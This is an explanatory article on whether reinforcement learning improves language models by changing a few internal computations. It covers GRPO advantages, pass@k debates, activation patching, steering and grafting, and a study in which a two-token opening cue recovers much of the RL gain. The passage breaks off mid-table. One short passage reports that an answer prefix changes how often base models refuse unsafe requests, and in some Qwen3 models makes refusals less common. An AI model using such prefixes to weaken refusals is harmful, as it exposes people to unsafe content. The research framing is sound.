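# Does reinforcement learning improve a language model by changing a few specific internal computations?

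## What it would mean for the gain to be local, and how to test it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries something, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Researchers agree that RL raises scores on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about what has to change inside the model for the scores to rise. Some think RL changes much of the model's computation. Others think it adjusts something small, perhaps how the model begins or formats its answers, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

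Most of the evidence comes from experiments from 2025 and 2026 on open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The experiments require access to the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading commercial systems.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, perhaps 28 of them in a model with 7 billion weights. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, using several "heads" that work in parallel. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any position is a running sum of everything the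 lower layers have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and call the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token an activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token solution takes 500 runs with the same weights, so changing one weight can affect every token. An early token can also redirect the rest of the solution, because every later run includes it in the input.

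### What on-policy RL does to the model

In on-policy RL, the trainer samples several answers to a problem from the current model, scores them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It then samples again from the changed model. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with the known solution, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR.

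GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. The result is a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gives four answers to one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If one answer is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the problem gives the model no push in either direction. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero in this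 case. The exact figures depend on whether the code computes the standard deviation with n or n − 1. With n − 1, a lone right answer gets +1.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. A single right answer among 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, gets an advantage of almost +8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and discusses a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would weaken the signal from problems the model nearly always fails.

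GRPO in its usual form gives every token of an answer the same advantage. A correct 500-token solution gets +1.73 on all 500 tokens, including filler. The reward carries no information about where in the answer the model went right, and ordinary training computes an adjustment for every weight in every layer, so nothing in the method confines the change to a small region. If the change does turn out to be small and concentrated, the reason must lie in what the model was like before training. For example, a token that already had a probability of 99.9% leaves almost nothing to adjust, so training mainly affects tokens where the model was undecided. The GRPO objective also limits the overall change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

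Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model to imitate selected texts. *DeepSeekMath* describes the methods with one formula, in which training raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1 and the texts come from outside the model, so training may push the model towards sentences it would hardly ever have written. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, the model generates those pairs before training and they stay fixed. GRPO draws fresh answers from the current model, and its coefficient can be negative. Using fresh answers seems to help on its own. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. Fresh and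 old samples worked about equally well early on, but fresh samples worked clearly better later.

On-policy RL can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes, so researchers have asked whether it teaches the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Their RL-trained models scored higher than the base models (the same models before RL) at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. The base model's lead was about 9% at k = 128 for a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics benchmark. They concluded that RL makes a model find more reliably what it could already find. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, likewise counted more questions lost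 than gained. In contrast, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and others, for the finding that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles these results by proposing that early training can narrow the range and long training widens it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to using pass@k to judge what RL teaches. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so more training on it cannot raise that figure and may lower pass@256 on other problems by making the answers less varied. When they updated a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems with no success in eight tries, its pass@256 on hard benchmarks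 rose above the base model's. They also found problems that the base model had failed 256 times but that became solvable during ordinary RL. These results are good evidence that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that it creates a new ability, because a problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256.

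The pass@k argument is about elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than giving it a new one. It doesn't show where in the network the change occurs. Making the model produce solutions it could already find more often could require small adjustments throughout the network, and a new skill could in principle be implemented in one attention head.

### Five senses of "local"

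Papers that call the effect of RL sparse, concentrated or localised may mean any of the following.

- Few token positions: the base and RL models assign nearly the same probabilities through most of an answer and part ways at a handful of tokens.
- Few features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, for instance the start of a new step in a calculation. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few of them.
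- Few circuit components: most attention heads and MLPs do what they did before, and the change lies in a small circuit, a subset of components and connections that is enough to produce the behaviour.
- Few layers.
- Few weights, wherever in the model they happen to be.

None of these senses implies another. If RL alters exactly one token choice in a typical answer, the new probability at that position may still come from tiny changes to every weight in the model, because practically every weight takes part in every run. A change to a single weight matrix, meanwhile, applies at every position and may shift thousands of token choices. Changing few layers also doesn't mean changing few weights, or vice versa. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, a change confined to one layer can affect about a quarter of a billion weights, while a change to one weight in ten thousand can be spread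 across all 28 layers.

Changed features may not match changed components one to one, because the residual stream is the sum of what many components write to it. Forty heads may each add a little along the same direction and together produce a large change in one feature, while a single head may write along many directions at once. A feature may also grow stronger at layer 20 because RL altered weights at layer 5. A list of changed features is therefore a poor guide to which weights to look at.

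### The tests

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations without changing them. For example, it might take the activation at one layer, at the last token of the problem, and predict whether the model's answer will be correct. If the probe does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the information is present in that activation.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one layer's output with the saved version, and measure how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" to "Paris". A sweep repeats this for each layer. Studies of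 RL can use two models instead of two prompts. The experimenter runs both models on the same text and copies activations from one into the other.

Steering adds a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it runs. A common way to get the direction is to average the activations over two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other. The strength needs tuning because a weak addition has no effect and a very strong one turns the output into nonsense.

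Ablation removes a component or a direction and measures what the model loses. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. In most situations, they prefer patching to either kind of ablation.

A graft copies trained weights, such as those of one layer or attention head, into another copy of the model. Unlike patching, which lasts for a single run, a graft changes the recipient for every prompt. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a graft to study ordinary pretraining. Their test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Early in training, the models they examined gave "John" a higher probability. Copying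 one attention head's weights from the fully trained model into the early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) produced 35 to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on model size.

### How much of the gain

That percentage is an instance of a measure that many of the RL studies also use. The recovery fraction is the share of the RL gain that an intervention on the base model reproduces:

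recovery fraction = (score with the intervention − base score) / (RL score − base score)

Suppose the base model solves 40% of a test set, the RL model solves 60%, and the base model with some direction added to its activations solves 55%. The intervention recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points gained through RL, so the recovery fraction is 0.75. A value of 1 means the intervention does as well as RL, and values above 1 or below 0 are possible.

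The counterpart for necessity starts from the RL model and takes the change away again:

share of the gain lost = (RL score − score with the change removed) / (RL score − base score)

If RL raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and putting the base model's activations back at the place being tested lowers the score to 50%, the share of the gain lost is 10 / 20, or 0.5.

"Removed" has to mean restored to the base model's state, not deleted. Suppose an attention head handles carrying in long addition, and RL leaves it unchanged. Deleting it from the RL model might still lower the score to 10%, a loss of 50 points, or 2.5 times the 20-point gain. That would show that the model needs the head for arithmetic, but it wouldn't show what training changed.

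The two fractions need not add up to 1, and they can disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. RL might change two components, A and B. If either is enough for the better behaviour (an OR gate), copying either one into the base model recovers the whole gain, but removing only one from the RL model loses none of it, because the other remains. If the behaviour requires both (an AND gate), copying only one recovers none of the gain, and removing one loses all of it. Du and colleagues report a result closer to the AND pattern. Ablating a small set of arithmetic features cut accuracy substantially, while ablating matched formatting features or random ones made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only a small part of the RL gain. They infer that the reasoning depends on a computation that the model has to sustain from step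 to step, which a fixed vector cannot supply. On their own, these results would also be consistent with the features needing another component that was not added.

Both fractions have the RL gain in the denominator, so a small gain makes them unstable. With 100 test problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is 5 percentage points, so a recovery fraction of 0.8 on a 3-point gain would mean very little. The same fraction on a 20-point gain over 500 problems would be a meaningful estimate, though still a rough one.

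Another weakness of accuracy is that it rises only when an answer changes from wrong to right, and usually many components contribute to that change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can therefore make one component seem responsible for the entire effect, because it happened to push the answer over the threshold, and make others seem irrelevant. Probabilities have a similar problem, since raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability. For exploratory work, they prefer to measure the difference between two logits. Studies of RL often can't use this measure, because a long solution has no single pair of tokens to compare.

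### Where the inference goes wrong

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read more strongly than their methods support. Several of the mistakes they describe are directly relevant to RL.

A probe can find information in the activations that no later layer uses. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, adds that the probe may extract it in a way unrelated to the model's own computation. If a probe predicts correctness better from the RL model's activations than from the base model's, RL may have added information that the model uses, or it may only have made the text tidier and the outcome easier to guess. To find out which, we need to alter that information in the activations and check whether the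 output changes accordingly.

A successful intervention can also mislead, because it may reach the RL model's score by a route that RL did not take. Suppose the base model loses 20 points only because it doesn't put its final answer in the box that the grading program reads. A steering direction that makes it use the box would recover the whole gain, but so would an extra sentence in the prompt, which RL doesn't change. RL itself may have taught the habit through slight changes in every layer. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples, and some part of many reported RL gains must come from fixing that. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, steering identifies a control handle. Showing that the model's own computation runs through that handle takes separate evidence, such as the same direction working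 on different kinds of problem.

Patching has a similar problem. An activation at layer 20 already contains the effects of layers 1 to 19. Copying the RL model's entire residual stream into the base model just before the output, at every token, makes the base model reproduce the RL model's predictions exactly, wherever the changed weights are. High recovery from a late patch is therefore nearly guaranteed and doesn't show where the change is. A graft is more informative here because it moves only the weights of the layer being tested. But a layer trained alongside other changed layers may not work properly among the old ones, so a failed graft doesn't rule the layer out.

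Tests of necessity can understate a component's role when the model has redundant components. Some models have backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that usually performs it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head would reveal only about 30% of its contribution. Experimenters can address this by disabling the suspected components together as well as one at a time, but this takes more computation as the number of components grows.

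Experiments that replace activations also need controls. In the same early checkpoint that preferred "John", Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name with one from a sentence that had a different name there. This moved the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names by +0.953, enough to reverse the model's preference. But a random vector of the same length moved the gap by +0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the original activation. Without this control, the result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the new activation had carried in useful information about names.

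For a claim about RL, the equivalent controls are random directions of equal strength, unrelated layers of equal size, and features that are active as often as the chosen ones. If a base model gains 10 points from a "reasoning direction" and 8 from a random one, that is little evidence that the direction is specific to reasoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls for ablation, patches of unrelated states, and tests on families of prompts that were not used to find the circuit. The new prompts guard against selection effects, because anyone who tries every head in a model and keeps the best will find one that seems to matter on the prompts used for the search. Dahiya and Blondin chose their heads on one set of prompts, fixed the choice, and measured the effect on another set with different names and sentence templates.

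## The first two tokens of an answer

The narrowest claim about where an RL gain lies concerns the transition from the prompt to the start of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set the first two tokens of a base model's answer and got roughly the accuracy that RL produces, without changing the model's weights. They worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 has released the training data and a second version of the model, trained with RL directly from the base model. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the base model scores 42%, compared with 78% when the two tokens are set and 75% for the RL model.

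The first token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second is the word "Okay". The prompt's last sentence lacks a full stop, and most of the base model's answers begin by supplying it. Accuracy depends heavily on whether a blank line or a single line break comes next. Of 2,000 ordinary answers from the base model, 29% opened with a full stop and a blank line, and 72% of those were correct. Another 56% opened with a full stop and a single line break, and 25% of those were correct. After a single line break, the model most often writes "Answer" and a bare guess, or "Problem" and a restatement of the question. After a blank line, it writes "Okay" 95% of the time and then works through the problem at length.

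### Splitting an answer into opening and rest

Wang and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a product:

p(opening, rest | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(rest | prompt, opening)

RL can raise accuracy by making good openings more common or by improving what the model writes after a given opening. To study the second effect alone, the experimenter inserts an opening as if the model had written it and lets the model continue, a technique called prefilling. An opening that changes the model's behaviour when prefilled is called a token cue.

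Finding a good cue doesn't require an answer key. A beam search builds openings one token at a time and keeps the 20 most probable, averaging the probabilities over 30 training problems and stopping at two tokens. For each opening and each problem, the model then writes 16 answers. The entropy of the final results measures how much they disagree:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 answers that end in result a. Sixteen identical results give an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two results gives 1 bit, and 16 different results give 4 bits. The search picks the opening with the lowest average entropy. For Olmo-3-7B, average entropy was 0.44 bits with that opening and 1.46 bits when the model generated its own.

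Agreement is only a stand-in for correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer 16 times. Agreement worked well on Olmo-3-7B. When Wang and colleagues checked 500 openings against the answer key, the best scored 78.4% and their cue scored 77.3%, ranking eighth. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where the lowest-entropy opening was the token that ends the text. About 94% of that model's answers had no readable result to begin with, and the formula counts missing results as agreeing with one another.

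### Simpler explanations for the jump

Wang and colleagues tested whether any strange opening would push the model out of a bad habit by trying ten random ones. Five were pairs of random tokens, and five were a blank line followed by a random token. The model scored between 27% and 47% with these, so the cue's effect is specific. The cue is also partly redundant, because either part works without the other. The model scores 76.6% with the full stop and blank line but without "Okay", and 74.9% with "Okay" but without the blank line.

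Longer answers don't seem to fully explain the cue's benefit. The cue does raise the average length from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, which lets the model do more computation. But some other openings produce about twice as many tokens as the cue and score below the ordinary base model. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

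A third possible explanation, that the base model solves the problems but loses credit for how it presents its answers, may account for a few points of the gain but can't account for most of it. Worked examples in the prompt should fix the presentation, yet with four of them Olmo-3-7B still scores 38.8% without a cue and 67.5% with one. The cue also makes the model less likely to write the answer line that the main prompt asks for (25% of answers contain one, down from 43%), although the grading program accepts a boxed answer instead.

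The cue has to come early to help. The model scores 69 to 71% when "Okay" starts the first or second paragraph, but 23 to 30% when it starts any of the next four, below the 38% it scored without the cue in that experiment. By the third paragraph, the model is usually already writing some other kind of text.

### What RL does to the opening

RL makes the cue much more common. Its probability in Olmo-3-7B rises from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, where the search selected "Alright" and a comma, it rises from 0.04 to 0.58. To find out where else the models differ, Wang and colleagues gave the base and RL models identical text and compared their predictions for each next token, using the KL divergence:

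KL = Σ p_RL(token) × log [p_RL(token) / p_base(token)]

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero when the models agree. Averaged over many answers, it is largest at the first two positions and small at later ones, whether the RL model or the base model wrote the text. Because an answer has thousands of later positions, each answer could still contain a few large differences, or many slight ones that add up, despite the low averages.

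*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the same peak in two other models with a similar measure. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the difference at the first token after mathematics RL was 19 times the level further into the answer for Qwen3-8B-Base and 9.8 times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training both models to follow instructions about format and wording instead produced even sharper peaks on AIME, about 70 and 107 times. After that training, the models shifted from opening with step-by-step work towards answering immediately, and they solved fewer AIME problems over repeated tries. Wei and colleagues report that choosing the opening by hand changes mathematical success, so by changing the opening, training can make a model worse at mathematics as well as better.

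Most of the favoured tokens were already likely in the base model. At the positions where the models differed most, the RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three 89% to 99% of the time. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise reports that RL rarely promotes tokens that had less than 1% probability in the base model. After the instruction training, however, the favoured first token on AIME had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model and 18 in the other.

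A rise in an opening's probability doesn't prove that the opening causes the gain in accuracy. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most likely token led to 87.7% accuracy and the twentieth to 85.4%, although the model was about 50,000 times more likely to choose the first. RL strengthened this preference further. Kim and No point out that GRPO gives all tokens in an answer equal credit, so it rewards a common opener even when later tokens are what made the answer correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same opener also begins most of the wrong answers and receives their negative advantages. If the opener had no effect on accuracy, the positive and negative advantages would cancel on average. A small difference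 in accuracy, like the 2 points on GSM8K, would be enough to produce a net push toward the opener, so RL could greatly increase its probability even though it barely affects accuracy.

So the case for Olmo-3-7B depends on intervention. Wang and colleagues had one model write the opening and the other write the rest, four times for each MATH-500 problem:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Correct (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
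|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 | 4,625 |
| Base | RL | 43.7 | 8,380 |
| RL | RL | 75.1 | 9,408 |
| RL | Base | 77.7 | 6,831 |

On this benchmark, accuracy depends almost entirely on which model writes the opening. Giving the base model an RL opening raises its accuracy by 36.0 points, compared with the 33.4 points gained from RL, for a recovery fraction of 1.08. Giving the RL model a base opening removes 31.4 of the 33.4 points, or 94%. The standard errors are about 1.4 points, so neither mixed row differs clearly from the unmixed row with the same opening.

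The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because an "opening" in this experiment is everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens. A base opening can therefore contain a complete wrong answer, which the RL model then has to recover from. The last row doesn't have this problem. In 99% of the RL model's answers, "Okay" and a comma follow the first blank line, and those two tokens alone give the base model the same 77.7% in this comparison.

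If RL improved only the opening of an answer, training would add little once the cue was supplied. Wang and colleagues tested this with 300 steps of GRPO in which every answer started with the cue and the cue tokens received no training signal. Before the first step, the cue alone matched about 100 steps of ordinary training on Olmo-3-7B and 50 on Qwen3-14B, and further training with the cue added little. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the cue alone recovered only about 0.8 of the gain on MATH-500, and training with the cue reached in 100 steps the accuracy that ordinary RL reached in 300. The rest of that gain must come from later in the answer or from openings that the search missed.

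### Traces of the cue in the weights

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cue inside the RL update, using their own run on Olmo-3-7B rather than Ai2's. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a change ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. Each ΔW had a rank of at most 64, so it could write along at most 64 independent directions. They examined the matrices through which attention and the MLPs write to the residual stream in all 32 layers.

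A singular value decomposition splits such a change into simple parts. For an input vector h:

ΔW h = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · h) uᵢ

Each part measures how far h points along a direction vᵢ, scales the result by a strength σᵢ, and adds that much of another direction uᵢ to the residual stream. Multiplying uᵢ by the matrix that converts the final vector into logits shows which tokens it favours. In the last MLP, the two strongest parts make up 55.9% of the update's squared size. They point towards variants of "Okay" and blank lines, and away from other openers such as "The".

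A part of the update that is large on paper may do nothing on a given input. So Wang and colleagues measured each part's energy fᵢ, the average of (σᵢ vᵢ · h)², at the moment when the model starts its answer, and computed how many parts share the work:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ fᵢ)² / Σᵢ fᵢ²

The ratio is 1 if a single part makes the whole contribution and 64 if 64 parts contribute equally. It averaged 1.62 for the MLPs and 1.56 for attention. From about layer 19 upwards, the combined output of the two most active parts mostly favours "Okay". In the lower layers it favours meaningless fragments of words, perhaps because the method ignores what later layers do to the vector. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related finding, that the single strongest part of an RL update captures the most important changes in token choice.

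This is good evidence that the update promotes the cue, but weak evidence that it does nothing else. The energy measurement covers only the start of the answer, where the model is choosing the cue. The same update applies at every later token, where other parts may be active. The analysis also does not remove the cue-related parts from the RL model to see how much of the gain disappears.

Wang and colleagues did test the opposite operation, which is to write a preference for the cue into the base model. They changed one matrix, the output of the last MLP. Let G be the gradient of the cue's log-probability with respect to that matrix, averaged over ten mathematics prompts. They looked for the change ΔW that raises the cue's probability most, for a fixed amount of disturbance to ordinary text:

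maximise ⟨G, ΔW⟩ while the average of |ΔW h|² stays below ε²

If C is the average of h hᵀ over ordinary text, the solution is proportional to G C⁻¹. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the edit along directions in which h usually has large components on ordinary text. They then scaled the edit until the cue's probability averaged 0.95 on the ten prompts.

Without any RL, the edited models were nearly as accurate as models given the cue, so editing one matrix is enough to reproduce most of the gain on MATH-500. The edit to Olmo-3-7B raised its perplexity on web text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text, by 0.04%, while RL raised it by 0.41%. However, the edit only imitates the RL run, which produced the same two tokens by changing matrices in every layer.

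### Where the cue gets its effect

"Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from the model's training data. After general pretraining, Olmo-3-7B went through mid-training, which uses a more selective mix of text. That mix includes 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces (long worked solutions written by other models), and 82.5% of them begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association matters, Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of mid-training, with 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the data. One was unchanged. In the second they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. They then measured MATH-500 accuracy with different words after the blank line:

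| Opening | Original data (%) | "Okay" renamed (%) | Renamed, and "Okay" moved to questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

A model trained on the original data follows "Chicken" with text about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, it follows "Chicken" with a comma, "let's see" and a solution, though the word still means a bird or a food in ordinary sentences. Moving "Okay" to the question labels stopped it from working as a cue, because the model now writes a new question after it. In a full run of 100 billion tokens with the renamed data, accuracy reached 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". The pattern also held in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, at lower accuracy. In another edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data. The instruction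 "Think duck duck goose" then scored 16.5%, up from 6.4%, and "Think step by step" scored 14.9%.

The evidence that training data can create or destroy a cue is strong, because it comes from retrained models rather than correlations. It is less clear how a cue normally gets its effect. "Okay" still worked after the renaming had removed it from mid-training, probably because it already helped at the end of pretraining. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces but scored 30.4% on the original data, nearly as much as "Okay", which a count of trace openings wouldn't predict. The model seems to have learned something more general about words that begin deliberation, which the mid-training data then strengthened.

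The cue affects refusals of unsafe requests as well as mathematics. Wang and colleagues gave the base model 200 unsafe requests. When its answer began with a space, "Okay" and a comma, the model refused 38% of them, and a safety classifier marked 42% of the answers as harmful. When they replaced the space with a full stop and a blank line, the model refused 82%, and the classifier marked 0.2% as harmful. This benefit is particular to Olmo. In two Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a blank line made refusals less common.

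These results suggest that RL could improve the model a lot with a small change because the base model already had a quick way of answering, a deliberate one, and a token that selected between them. Running RL on the "Chicken" model could show whether training promotes whichever word the data has tied to reasoning, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Harder problems

The swap experiment used only MATH-500. Scores for Ai2's RL model follow a different pattern on other benchmarks. The recovery fraction in the last column compares the base model's score when given the cue to the RL model's score without it.

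| Benchmark | Base (%) | Base with cue (%) | RL (%) | RL with cue (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 1.1 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 0.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 0.6 |
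| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 | 0.5 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, the fraction falls as the problems get harder. The two columns with the cue show why, because they use the same opening and differ only in the model that continues from it. On AIME 2024, the base model scores 23.3% with the cue and the RL model scores 34.4%, so RL improved the rest of the answer by about 11 points, nearly half of its total gain there. The same comparison shows no improvement on MATH-500, which is why the swap experiment didn't detect one.

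AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 0.5 is a rough figure. With 32 tries per problem, random sampling adds an error of about 1 point to each score. That is too small to explain the 11-point gap on those 30 problems, though another 30 might give a different gap. OlympiadBench, with 300 problems, shows a gap of about 6 points in the same direction. On AIME 2024, the cue also raises the chance of at least one success in 16 tries from 52% to 57%, while RL raises it to 69%. The cue mostly makes the base model more consistent on problems it could already solve, while RL appears to have made it able to solve some extra problems.

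On GSM8K, RL also made the rest of the answer worse. From the same opening, the base model scores 85.9% and the RL model 64.0%. The RL model still solves 97% of these problems at least once in 16 tries, so it hasn't lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. A recovery fraction of 2.6 means that RL left much of the available improvement unused, not that RL was imitated very successfully.

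Difficulty may not fully explain how much of the RL gain the cue recovers. For Qwen3-14B, the cue recovers 0.99 of the gain on MATH-500, 1.2 on AIME 2024 and 0.96 on AIME 2025, so the fraction doesn't fall as the problems get harder. Wang and colleagues trained that RL model for 300 steps on 7,500 problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, whereas the Olmo-3-7B model in the table comes from Ai2's own training. Perhaps a short run mainly changes the opening, and more extensive training also improves what follows. Olmo-3-32B, which Wang and colleagues trained with the short recipe, fits this only partly. The cue recovers 0.77 of its gain on MATH-500 and 0.76 on AIME 2025, so the fraction doesn't fall with difficulty, but it isn't close to 1. Measuring the fraction at several points in one long training run would separate the effect of difficulty from that of training.

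### Other prompts and other models

If RL mainly teaches a model to open its answer in a certain way after a certain prompt, then a different prompt should hide much of the gain, and this happens with Ai2's RL model. Ai2 trained it with a prompt that asks for the result on a line marked "Answer:". The model scores 75.0% on MATH-500 with that prompt, but the same model scores 52.8% with another common prompt, which asks for the result in a box. Supplying the cue under the box prompt raises its score to 77.5% and raises the base model's score from 35.2% to 73.6%. Without the cue, the RL gain is 33 points under the "Answer:" prompt and 18 under the box prompt.

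The effect is larger in other models. The RL version of Olmo-3-32B falls from 89.7% to 54.3% when the prompt changes, and the cue raises it to 92.4%. Qwen3-14B gained 14.6 points from RL under its training prompt but only 3 under the other prompt. An evaluation with an unfamiliar prompt can therefore badly understate what an RL model can do. A comparison between base and RL models also partly measures how well the prompt matches the one used in training.

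None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B improved its accuracy, and they lowered it when the prompt included worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had trained further on mathematical text, already writes out solutions and scores 63%, and the best opening adds only about 3 points. Wei and colleagues nevertheless found that mathematics RL changed this model's predictions most at the first token. This suggests that RL can change predictions most at the start of an answer even when openings have little effect on accuracy, but the comparison is loose because the two groups used different prompts.

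The cue also loses most of its value once a model has gone through supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, as most models in public use have. It adds 1.6 points to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 and nothing to the score of the version trained for long reasoning. RL can still improve such models. In Kim and No's experiments, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 53.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500. That model's accuracy on GSM8K hardly varied across 20 different first tokens. If the first token matters as little on MATH-500, it can explain only a small part of the 18.6-point gain.

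## A few word choices later in the answer

When the opening explains only part of the RL gain, the rest must come from later tokens. Several groups have looked for those tokens by combining tokens from the base and RL models in a single answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took about 4% of the tokens from the RL model and the rest from the base model. The mixed answers recovered 90.5% of the RL gain on 120 AIME problems.

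### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

Zhang and colleagues call their procedure RL-REPLACE. It writes each token as follows:

1. Both models read the prompt and everything written so far, and each computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The procedure compares the two models' most likely tokens.
3. If they differ, it writes the RL model's most likely token. If they are the same, it draws a token at random from the base model's probabilities, somewhat sharpened towards the likelier ones.
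4. It adds the new token to the text that both models read, and starts again. It stops when the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

The main pair of models was Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained from it with GRPO. Each method made 16 attempts at every AIME problem from 2022 to 2025:

| Method | Correct (%) | Solved at least once in 16 tries (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
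| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 | 0.17 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 0.35 |
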